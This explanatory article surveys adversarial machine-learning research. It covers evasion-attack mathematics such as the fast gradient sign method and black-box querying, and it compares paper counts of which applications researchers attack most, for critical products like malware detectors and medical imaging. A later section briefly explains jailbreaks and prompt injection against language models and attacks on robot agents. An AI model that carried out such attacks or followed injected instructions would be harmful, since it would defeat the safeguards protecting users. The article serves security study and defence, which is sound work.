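# Which AI applications attack research has targeted most, and what that means for critical products

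## How machine-learning models are attacked, and what makes a use mission-critical

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Early work focused on spam, and in 2004 researchers showed that senders could get messages past the simple classifiers in spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 papers on the subject on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025).

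Researchers have attacked image classifiers far more often than face recognition, malware detection or medical imaging systems. Whether this should worry buyers of critical products depends on what the published attacks involve and on what "critical" means.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image or a file, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on examples with known labels rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs match the known labels as often as possible.

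*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the work dates from 2013) describes the simplest case, a classifier with two labels. The classifier computes a single score g(x) from the input x and labels the input "malicious" if the score is zero or above and "legitimate" if it is below zero. A classifier with many labels typically computes a score for each and returns the label with the highest score.

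An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and in images the change is often too slight for a person to see. To get a malicious file past a detector, the attacker only has to move the file's score across the detector's threshold, and the file can remain malicious. Biggio and colleagues point out that if the score barely crosses, the defender can undo the attack by shifting the threshold slightly. A careful attacker therefore pushes the score as far past the threshold as the permitted changes allow.

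### The mathematics of evasion

Let y be the correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss J(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. An evasion attack leaves θ alone and raises the loss by changing the input:

$$\max_{\delta} \; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

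Here δ is the list of changes, one for each input value, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of them in absolute size. The constraint means no pixel value may change by more than ε. Other attacks limit the number of values that change, or their total change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε makes an attack more likely to succeed but also makes the alteration easier to see. A success rate therefore means little without the ε used.

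In this version, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker instead minimises the loss for that label. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these two aims error-generic and error-specific; most other papers call them "untargeted" and "targeted".

For a neural network, no simple formula gives the exact maximum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a shortcut. Close to x, they treated the loss as a straight-line function of the input:

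$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ records how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. The right-hand side is largest when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient and one step. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times. The best known of them, projected gradient descent, brings the input back inside the permitted range after each step.

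A small calculation shows why such tiny changes can matter. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel: 3,072 values in all, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier's score is linear, meaning that it multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every value that has a negative weight by 0.03. That is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. One such change moves the score by 0.0003 on average, which is next to nothing. But all the changes push the same way, and together they move it by

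$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 \approx 0.92$$

provided that no value runs off the end of its scale. An image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.42, and the label flips. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule: the shift is ε times the mean absolute weight times the number of input values, so it grows with the size of the input while the change to any single pixel stays the same.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, because when each value moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the contributions cancel. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift is 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the attacker's. A product can therefore pass every test with grainy or badly lit pictures and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

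Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples with ε at 0.25. Training on images with random noise of that size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, reduced it to 17.9%. These are early results on an easy task, and later attacks are stronger than a single gradient step.

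Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. This explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the regions of input space in which a network is exactly linear, and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions. The network was also less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The 0.92 is therefore exact for a linear score but only a rough approximation for a deep network, although the gradient-sign method still works on deep networks.

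### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Attackers' capabilities vary widely. One attacker can edit the image file that reaches the classifier, while another controls only an object in front of a camera and has to account for distance, angle and lighting.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradient directly. Few outsiders have that knowledge of a commercial product. Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming it as a way to test a system against the worst case. That seems right, but it also means that a white-box success rate does not predict what an outsider would achieve.

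In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a cloud service that charges per call, but far more than a login screen allows if it locks after five failures. The taxonomy also has a grey-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

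Attackers can get around the query limit through transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on a different one. The attacker trains a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the result to the real target. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes between attackers who train the substitute on reference data and those who have the target's own training data, which is a much stronger assumption. Attackers can also use substitutes to attack models that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

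Biggio and colleagues compared the two levels of attacker knowledge on a detector of malicious PDF files. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and described each by how often about 100 structural keywords appeared in it. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. An attacker with full knowledge could almost always evade a linear classifier with 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who knew only the type of classifier and its features, and trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, did only slightly worse.

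That attacker still knew which features the detector uses. This is a large part of what there is to know about a detector, and vendors do not usually publish it.

The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the threshold, which left the attack with no slope to follow. Evasion rose sharply when the researchers added a term that drew each file towards the typical harmless one. An attack can therefore fail because it is weak, even if the model is not robust, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of published defences that stronger attacks soon broke.

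Evasion is one of several kinds of attack on machine learning. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data or the model itself during training so that the finished model misbehaves. In model theft, which NIST's taxonomy lists as model extraction, the attacker queries the model to recover its architecture or weights. In data extraction, the attacker recovers private records from the model's training data.

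### Four applications

An image classifier names what is in a photograph, such as a stop sign. Most uses have no obvious attacker, but a saboteur might want a car to misread a sign, and someone posting banned pictures would want a content filter to miss them.

Face recognition takes a photograph or video of a face and returns either the person's identity or whether the face matches a stored one. An impostor wants to be matched with someone else, while a person on a watch list wants to avoid a match.

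A malware detector examines a file, or a record of what a program does when it runs, and classifies the file or program as malicious or harmless. An attacker wants to disguise a malicious program so that the detector classifies it as harmless, without stopping the program from working.

A medical-imaging model takes an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of tissue and returns a diagnosis or an outline around a suspicious area. The motive for an attack is less obvious here, but a clinic that bills for unnecessary treatment could profit from a false diagnosis, as could anyone with a stake in a drug trial's outcome.

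### What makes a use mission-critical

IEEE's explanatory page *Mission Critical* applies the term to any component whose failure would directly prevent an organisation from achieving its core objective, with examples including flight control, power grids, trading platforms and hospital information systems. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *mission critical*, is narrower. It covers national security systems and information whose loss or misuse would have a debilitating effect on a government agency's mission, so it would exclude a private hospital's scan reader.

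A function is mission-critical here if its failure stops an organisation's main work, opens it to attack or endangers people. This definition is broad enough to compare malware detectors with models that read medical scans. It makes criticality depend on how a model is used, so the same image classifier is critical when it reads road signs for a car but not when it sorts holiday photographs.

Within that broad class, a use is safety-critical if a failure injures someone and security-critical if a failure lets an adversary in. Engineers have long made this distinction. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) surveys how different engineering communities understand critical systems. It finds that safety engineers start from harm in the outside world, meaning death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, while security engineers start from the adversary and try to prevent unauthorised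 disclosure of information, tampering with it and denial of service.

Medical imaging and road-sign recognition are safety-critical. Malware detection is security-critical, as is face recognition when it is used to unlock an account or a door. American procurement policy also treats security software as critical. NIST's definition of *critical software*, written for a presidential order on cybersecurity, includes any software that "performs a function critical to trust". According to FCW's *NIST defines 'critical software' under the cyber EO* (2021), the definition covers identity and credential management, as well as endpoint protection, which is software that protects individual computers against malware.

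In practice, security-critical and safety-critical products differ in what causes their failures. A security-critical product faces adversaries from its first day in service, because its purpose is to keep them out. A safety-critical product mostly faces accidents, whose frequency its makers can estimate from past use. Deliberate attacks make those estimates unreliable because an attacker can choose the worst direction, which in the worked example did 55 times the damage of random noise. Uptime, a common engineering target for critical systems, doesn't reveal the problem either, because a classifier under an evasion attack keeps running but returns wrong answers.

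A model's wrong answer also does not necessarily lead to an injury. Rushby describes how safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a state that can lead to an accident, from the accident itself. Two aircraft that come too close are a hazard, but they collide only if the pilots also fail to notice or to turn away. A misread scan is similarly a hazard. Whether it harms the patient depends on whether a radiologist also reads the scan, and on what the hospital does when the radiologist and the model disagree. A malware detector may likewise be the only barrier or one of several.

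## Which applications researchers have attacked most

The best-known ranking of attacked applications comes from Adversa's *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, published in April 2021. Adversa is an Israeli company that researches AI security and advises businesses on it. Its teams, led by Alex Polyakov and Eugene Neelou, examined 1,932 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2010 to 2019 and found more than 1,000 attack cases against 58 applications. The papers came from arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work without peer review.

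| Application | What the model does | Share of attack cases | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Names what a picture shows | 43.4% | 434 |
| Face recognition | Identifies a face or matches it to a stored one | 6.7% | 67 |
| Data analytics | Makes predictions from records, in many industries | 6.4% | 64 |
| Malware detection | Labels files or programs as malicious or harmless | 4.3% | 43 |
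| Speech recognition | Turns speech into text | 3.0% | 30 |
| Sentiment analysis | Rates a text as favourable or unfavourable | 2.9% | 29 |
| Object detection | Finds and labels the objects in a scene | 2.7% | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning | Chooses actions, after training by trial and reward | 2.7% | 27 |
| Semantic segmentation | Labels every pixel of a picture | 2.0% | 20 |
| Medical imaging | Reads scans and other medical pictures | 1.9% | 19 |
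| 48 other applications | Various | 24.1% | 241 |

Adversa gives the total only as "over 1000", so the real numbers are slightly higher than those in the last column. Image classification had about ten times as many cases as malware detection and 23 times as many as medical imaging. The 48 applications in the bottom row average five cases each. Adversa's examples of the wider range of targets include machine translation, lending decisions, fact checking and electrodiagnosis (diagnosis from the body's electrical signals).

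Adversa categorized each case by the practical task of the attacked model and its dataset. CIFAR-10, for example, is a benchmark dataset of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. An attack on a network that sorts these photographs counts as image classification, although nobody sells a product that does this job. Malware detection, by contrast, is both a task and a product category. The top row of the table therefore mixes attacks on things people use with attacks on laboratory exercises, and readers cannot use the table to separate the two.

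With only 19 cases in medical imaging, individual coding decisions also matter. A researcher who fools a classifier of skin photographs has attacked both image classification and medical imaging. If Adversa's staff filed 20 such papers under image classification, the true number for medical imaging is about twice what the table shows, while image classification would fall only from 434 to 414. Adversa does not define an attack case or report checking how often two readers categorized the same paper the same way. The large gaps in the table would remain even with many such errors, but the order of the lower rows could change, since only 11 cases separate speech recognition from medical imaging.

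### What Adversa left out

Adversa counted only papers that involve an attacker with malicious intent. It excluded papers that use adversarial examples to explain how a model reaches its answers, papers that use adversarial training only to make models more reliable, and papers on the general robustness of safety-critical systems. It also excluded papers on fairness or transparency unless they covered attacks or defences.

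For critical products, the exclusion of safety-critical robustness matters most. The rule is reasonable for a study of security, but it probably lowers the share of medical imaging more than that of malware detection. Researchers who alter scans to test a diagnostic model can easily present the work as a reliability test, whereas those who write about evading a malware detector can hardly avoid mentioning an attacker.

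The choice of server also affects the results. Adversa chose the largest open collection it could find because it wanted to measure research interest rather than quality. Machine-learning researchers routinely post there, but clinicians publish mostly in journals, so the results may again miss some medical work. Adversa attributes 47% of the papers to the United States and 13.5% to China, but expects the real Chinese number to be significantly higher because of the language barrier and a more closed research environment.

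The application table covers 2010 to 2019, but it mostly shows what researchers attacked in 2018 and 2019, when 84% of the papers appeared. Adversa counted 19 papers for 2010 to 2014 combined, then 20 in 2015, 56 in 2016, 218 in 2017, 617 in 2018 and 1,002 in 2019. It found more than 1,500 further papers for 2020, which the table leaves out. The total of over 3,500 papers in Adversa's publicity presumably includes the 2020 papers.

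Adversa, the report's publisher, also gains commercially from making attacks look numerous and urgent. Its press release for the report describes its business as "developing applied security measures for Artificial Intelligence" and offers services from risk assessment to complete security programmes. The report calls the AI industry "terrifyingly unprepared" for attacks, and the press release adds that each of the 60 models most common in industry has at least one vulnerability, which no count of papers could establish. But Adversa gains little from ranking image classification above malware detection, and the opposite order would arguably have been better for its business. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than Adversa's broader claims about the industry's vulnerability.

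### Papers at four security conferences

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by a group of academics and industry researchers, offers a smaller and more careful count. It covers the 1,549 papers from the four leading academic computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. The researchers began with the sessions on machine learning, then scanned the titles and abstracts of all the other papers and found some relevant ones in sessions on other subjects, such as malware. This left 131 candidates.

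They dropped 43 of these. Some dealt with federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Others dealt with secure or efficient computation, or were high-level analyses that proposed no attack or defence. Two of the researchers independently read each of the remaining 88 papers and answered the same 12 questions about it, then compared their answers.

By their count, 63% of the 88 papers (about 55) ran experiments on image data, and only 5% (about 4) considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. The low share for security products is surprising because the papers come from security conferences.

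But the 5% looks too low. In their full list of the 88 papers, Apruzzese and colleagues mark five as using malware data, two as using phishing data and five as using network data. The malware papers alone make up nearly 6% of the list. All 12 make up 14%, but not every network paper is about intrusion detection; one is about a system that infers which websites a person visits from traffic patterns. A fair range for security detection is therefore 6% to 14%, which means image papers outnumber security detection papers by between 5 to 1 and 11 to 1. The categories also overlap, since both phishing papers and one malware paper count as image papers too. A phishing detector, for example, may compare screenshots of web pages.

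The share of papers on images fell from above 75% in 2019 to 50% by 2021, when audio became prominent and papers on graphs and games appeared. But the conferences also accepted more papers on attacks and defences, 41 in 2021 against 23 in 2019. Half of 41 is slightly more than three-quarters of 23, so researchers were still publishing about as many image papers while adding other subjects.

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that in 89% of the papers, the researchers considered only neural networks. This leaves out much of what security companies use, since decision trees and similar methods do better in some of their tasks. Only about 20% of the papers included a real system, which Apruzzese and colleagues defined broadly enough to include very popular models with realistic uses, such as the object detector YOLO. In the other papers, researchers attacked models they had built themselves,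 usually on benchmark datasets. Most of the 55 image papers therefore show how vulnerable a method is, but provide little direct evidence about any product in service.

Evasion was the subject of 52% of the papers, compared with 81.0% of the attack cases in Adversa's count. Poisoning and membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a person's data was in the training set, were each the subject of about a fifth of the papers. Poisoning was getting more attention by 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that a 2020 industry survey contributed to this, because the companies surveyed named poisoning as their main worry.

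### A dataset compiled with a language model

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) wanted to build a tool that estimates how exposed a given system is to each kind of attack, so they needed a large collection of published success rates. They searched academic databases with terms that combined attack types, such as "evasion attack", with fields of application, such as computer vision or cybersecurity. They kept papers published since 2010 in a chosen list of high-impact journals and conferences. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the attacked model, the dataset, the attacker's knowledge and the success rate from each paper, and used a second prompt to clean up ambiguous entries.

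Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the dataset and cybersecurity for 21%. The number of vision papers began to rise steeply in 2017 and peaked in 2021. During that period, there were three times as many vision papers as cybersecurity papers and ten times as many as papers on language.

The researchers checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8, which is modest for a dataset meant to supply numerical success rates. Errors affect the shares by field less, because a language model is more likely to copy the wrong figure from a results table than to misclassify a paper about malware as one about photographs.

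Attack research as a whole kept growing after the 2021 peak. NIST's count for 2021 to mid-2024 averages over 3,000 papers a year, about twice Adversa's figure for 2020. Researchers may have shifted from vision to other subjects, or vision attacks may have become too familiar for the selective venues that Shapira and colleagues searched. Their data fit either explanation.

The dataset also records how much the attacker knows. In computer vision, about 55% of attacks are white-box. In cybersecurity and language, about 55% are black-box, as are 60% of attacks on network systems. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is because vision models and their training data are often public, while security products are proprietary. The difference is not large, but it means image attacks have a slightly smaller lead among attacks that an outsider without the model could attempt.

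### Why the counts differ

| Count | Where the papers come from | Vision or images | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa, by application | Preprints, 2010–2019 | 43.4% (image classification only) | 4.3% (malware detection only) |
| Adversa, by field or industry | The same preprints | 65% (all computer vision) | 17% (cybersecurity industry) |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Four security conferences, 2019–2021 | 63% (image data) | 5% stated, up to 14% by their own list |
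| Shapira and colleagues | Selected journals and conferences, from 2010 | 56% (computer vision) | 21% (cybersecurity) |

The figures for vision are closer than they first appear, because image classification is only one task within computer vision. Adversa's table also lists face recognition, object detection, segmentation and medical imaging, and the five together make up 56.7%. Adversa's total for all vision applications is 65%. By data type, images make up 60.8% of the attacked datasets in its collection, followed by text at 10.0%, structured records at 5.5% and binary files at 4.3%. Three groups with different sources and methods put vision between 56% and 65%, which makes its share the best-supported number in these counts.

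The share of papers on attacks against security applications ranges from 4% to 21%, mostly because the categories differ in breadth. The 4.3% from 2021 covers only malware detection, while the 21% from 2025 covers cybersecurity as a whole, including spam filters, phishing detectors and intrusion detection. When Adversa sorted its own papers by industry instead of application, cybersecurity came second with 17%, close to the figure from Shapira and colleagues. The difference between 4.3% and 21% is therefore not evidence that attacks on security products have multiplied fivefold.

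Other critical uses also have larger shares when cases are sorted by industry. The internet industry leads with 23%, biometrics has 16%, automotive 13% and healthcare 9%. Healthcare's share is almost five times that of medical imaging. Automotive has nearly three times the combined share of object detection and segmentation, so many of its cases must have come from other rows of the application table, most likely attacks on road-sign classifiers. Adversa sorted cases by the purpose of the attacked model and its data, so an attack on a segmentation model for dashboard cameras counted as automotive. It doesn't explain which industry it chose for general-purpose photographs, such as those of cats and lorries, and that choice affects every share in the list because image classification makes up 43.4% of cases.

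Both ways of sorting are valid. A hospital that wants to know how often researchers have tried to fool models that read medical scans can use the application count, which is about 19 cases in a thousand. The industry count better reflects the total attention healthcare receives, including research on models that work on patient records or heart signals.

Search terms account for some of the remaining difference. Shapira and colleagues included cybersecurity in their queries, so they would have found papers on evading detectors even when the researchers didn't call their work adversarial machine learning. That choice partly determined cybersecurity's share of the results. Apruzzese and colleagues used no search terms and instead read titles and abstracts, which is feasible for 1,549 papers but not for a whole literature.

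The results also depend on what each survey counts. Adversa reports that 49.0% of its 1,932 papers, or about 947, are about attacks, yet it found over 1,000 attack cases. Either some papers supplied several cases or some cases came from papers on defences. Apruzzese and colleagues counted each paper once but let it appear under several data types, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. In the dataset of Shapira and colleagues, a paper that tests a white-box and a black-box attack in two fields produces four records, so their shares of publications are a safer guide to research attention than shares of records would be.

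### Language models and agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from research done before the wide use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Adversa put 13% of attacks under language, including speech recognition. Its search rules only roughly matched those behind NIST's figure, but if we treat the two counts as comparable, Adversa's 1,932 papers are about one in eight of those posted by the middle of 2024, and its 43.4% for image classification describes only that earliest eighth.

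Someone attacking a language model usually writes text instead of adjusting pixels, as they would to attack an image classifier. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. A prompt often has no single correct answer, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack before they can report a success rate.

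*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides one measure of how this work has grown, though Silva was studying whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by their titles and abstracts. The papers came from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 422 were mainly about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 127 were mainly about adversarial robustness. By a separate measure that allowed several labels per paper, 21.4% of the safety papers, or about 467, involved designing attacks. Silva also found that safety researchers had moved over time from trying to understand models towards attacking and constraining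 language models.

The 549 papers on red-teaming and robustness can't be compared with Adversa's 434 cases of image classification to show that researchers now attack language models more than image classifiers. Silva defined safety research as work on highly capable systems and put the robustness of narrower models in another class, together with methods for explaining models, so an attack on an ordinary image classifier would fall into that other class. Image attacks would be under-represented even with a different definition, because the ten conferences include neither the major computer-vision conferences nor the four security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues searched.

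Researchers have also begun to attack agents, which are systems that let a model take actions as well as produce answers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on agents with a physical body in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. These agents are mainly robots controlled by a language model or a combined vision-and-language model. By 15 August 2026, the researchers had collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences by starting from earlier surveys and adding newer work. They do not claim the collection is complete. In 50 of the 58 attack records, the target was a robot with such a model directly in its control loop.

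These attacks mostly target the robot's perception, where it takes in pictures, sound and other sensor readings, and the interface that turns the model's output into movements. Researchers have done far less work on attacks against the robot's long-term memory, network connections and communication with other robots. Some of the older work on image classifiers probably carries over to perception, because an attacker can use the same techniques there. Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure research attention, not the likelihood of a real-world attack.

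The three older counts show that image classification led by a wide margin up to about 2020 and that vision as a whole still led in 2021. Those counts stop too early or group their papers too coarsely to compare attacks on image classifiers with attacks on language models, and neither Silva nor Liu and colleagues make that comparison, so these sources don't show which target receives more attention in 2026. Attacks on language models have clearly grown fast, but showing that they have overtaken image attacks would require a count that uses the same search rules for both.

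### Attack papers and defence papers

An application that attracts many attacks may also attract many defences, so the balance between the two affects what a high count means. In Adversa's collection, 49.0% of papers were on attacks and 47.2% on defences, and the rest were surveys and software tools. For the four security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues give the share of attack papers as 72% in the main text and 75% in the appendix.

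*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) helps explain the difference. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 large surveys of AI security and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 for papers from security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 for those from AI venues. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at security conferences, and Adversa looked mostly at preprints by machine-learning researchers, so each result is roughly consistent with Zhang's figures.

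Computer vision is an exception among the AI venues. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, the largest vision conference, and by 10 to 1 and 17 to 1 at two others, while several general machine-learning conferences have slightly more defence papers than attack papers. The two highest ratios are exact whole numbers, which suggests they rest on very few defence papers, perhaps one or two each. Still, attack papers outnumber defence papers at all three vision conferences, so the field with the most attacks does not seem to have a matching number of defences, at least in the venues where vision researchers publish.

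Zhang examined 21 more surveys and reported an average of 2.15 attack papers for each defence paper. That figure probably overstates the imbalance in the literature. It is an average of separate ratios, so a few surveys with high ratios raise it, and Zhang could calculate a ratio for only 15 of the 21. His averages imply totals of about 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers, or 1.6 to 1.

A deeper problem is that surveys are not a random sample of the field. The most lopsided of the 16 covers black-box attacks on image classifiers and similar models, so it naturally cites far more attack papers than defence papers, at a ratio of 34 to 1. Surveys of defensive methods cite more defence papers than attack papers. The overall ratio therefore depends on which subjects people chose to survey.

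The labels matter for face recognition too. One of the 16 surveys, with a ratio of 3.69 to 1, covers tools that people use to keep face recognition systems from identifying them. Zhang classifies these tools as attacks because they work by defeating the system, but they protect the person in the photograph. Some of the research counted as attacks on face recognition is therefore privacy work, and the researchers who did it would not consider the system's failure a harm.

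In Zhang's data, attack papers began to outnumber defence papers in about 2016. The gap was widest in 2021, when vision papers also peaked in Shapira and colleagues' dataset. The gap narrows after 2022, but Zhang warns that this may not reflect a change of direction, because surveys take years to write and cite little recent work. However, Liu and colleagues' records are nearly balanced in one new area, with 58 for attacks and 61 for defences.

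Zhang attributes the overall imbalance to the different standards that attack and defence papers face. To publish an attack, a researcher has to break one model once, often under favourable conditions, but to publish a defence they have to show that it holds up against many attacks, including ones designed to beat it, without making the model much less accurate. This seems right, and it fits the long series of broken defences in NIST's taxonomy. But the imbalance may partly reflect what people publish rather than what they do. Companies have good reason to keep their protections secret, as Zhang acknowledges, while academics have good reason to publish the weaknesses they find. A shortage of published defences for a product is therefore weak evidence that its maker has none.

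## Three views of what the counts mean for critical products

A bank or hospital deciding whether to buy a product can read these counts in three ways. They may be a warning about the product, or they may only reflect what researchers find convenient to study. They may also concern just one component, the model, whose failure matters less than the state of the system around it. Each reading has serious defenders, although only Adversa was writing about its own counts.

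### Attacks as a reason for distrust

Adversa writes that the most popular AI applications are also "the most scrutinized". It adds that two of them, malware detection and face recognition, "undermine trust" in the AI on which mission-critical products depend, and presumably means that successful attacks on them do so. It leaves out most of the steps in between, which would run roughly like this:

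1. Researchers concentrate on the applications that many organisations use, just as criminals have always gone after popular software.
2. Some of these applications, including face recognition and malware detection, exist to withstand an adversary.
3. An evasion attack gets the adversary past such a product, so it defeats the product's main function.
4. Attacks carry over between similar models, so a success against one is evidence about the others.
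5. Organisations therefore have reason to distrust AI at the core of these products until the makers show that it resists attack.

The argument depends most on its third step. Suppose a malware detector catches 99 of every 100 malicious files in a test. If a criminal can edit one file until it passes and then send that version to every customer, the 99% rate does not predict whether the detector will catch the file they receive. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a product whose opponents choose its inputs, though it is reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

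The same inference is much weaker for safety-critical products such as scan readers. A successful attack could still injure a patient, but it would not show that the product fails at its ordinary work. Both of Adversa's examples are security-critical.

In the fourth step, Adversa's experts matched industries that use similar models, so an attack on face recognition in biometrics also counts as a risk to surveillance. These matches are expert judgements, not tests of whether a given attack transfers.

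Steps two to four hardly depend on the number of papers. One easy, repeatable attack would be enough to show that a detector fails at its purpose, while 43 attacks that work only in a laboratory would not. Adversa's conclusion about trust could therefore hold even if research attention were unrelated to industrial use.

### Attention to what is easy to study

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defending against adversarial examples study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. In the standard game, the attacker receives a random input from a dataset, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model's label changes. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers. The rules go back to the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, where they were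 meant as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solutions would, it was hoped, carry over to harder problems. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this account of the intention is first-hand.

Real attackers work under other rules, which Gilmer and colleagues sort by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can see | None found |
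| A given input with visible changes, as long as the content survives | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks normal to people nearby | A disguise that beats a watch-list camera while guards look on |
| Anything that delivers a particular content or payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a product whose attackers would need to make changes people can't notice, and found no compelling case. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping, so the uploader doesn't need to hide the edits. Malware authors have no reason to start from a random file in somebody's training data.

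They also tested whether success in the standard game carries over to other kinds of attack. The leading defence for a dataset of handwritten digits had withstood other researchers' attacks under the usual rules. When the team changed only the background pixels, by large and obvious amounts that left the digit readable, the defence stopped none of the attacks. A cruder attack, which drew one line across the image at a random angle, found an error in a median of six queries without using any knowledge of the model's weights, design or training data.

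Gilmer and colleagues were writing about defence papers, three years before Adversa published its ranking, but their argument can be extended to the counts. On this view, researchers favour tasks with public data, quick scoring and an agreed measure of success. Image classification offers all three, so its share of papers reflects convenience and is little guide to risk or importance. Adversa accepts much of this. It says image data dominates partly because images are easier to attack and visible evidence makes a demonstration more convincing.

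Apruzzese and colleagues add that companies keep most of their systems closed, and that outsiders often cannot see a system's output or even tell that it has acted on them. Someone who wants to study a social network's spam filter has to guess at its design, while anyone can download CIFAR-10. They also point to the neglect of cost, which 27% of the 88 security papers they read do not mention. They stress that each paper is legitimate on its own; the gaps appear because so many researchers make the same choices.

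This criticism does not apply equally to all the applications in Adversa's table. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion because it started from realistic attackers. They do fault two later malware papers for allowing the attacker only a few changes to a file's features. A buyer may therefore learn more from a malware case than from an image classification case, though the table has far more of the latter. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the 2018 critique deals mostly with computer vision and neural networks, and with papers written before companies used machine learning as widely as they did by 2022.

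Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so on this reasoning they make it easier to attack. In a separate passage, Goodfellow replies that the number of errors is usually not what matters for security. An attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. The fast gradient sign method produces errors with these properties. This seems a fair reply, and it means that a toy problem can expose a real weakness even if nobody would attack a product under its rules.

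A low count isn't reassuring either. Adversa warns that applications with fewer attacks "might be at greater risk", because researchers have less interest in building defences for them. By that reasoning, medical imaging could be more exposed than image classification because researchers have attacked it less. But Adversa also writes that there are "almost no efficient defenses" for AI systems. If so, image classifiers have gained little protection from the attention, and the gap in risk should be small. The warning is more convincing if it claims only that makers have less idea what to test for when few people have looked for weaknesses.

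### The whole system and the attacker's costs

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. They ask when an organisation should pay for a robust model, one that an adversary cannot easily fool. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Raff and colleagues estimate that training them takes 100 to over 1,000 times more computation.

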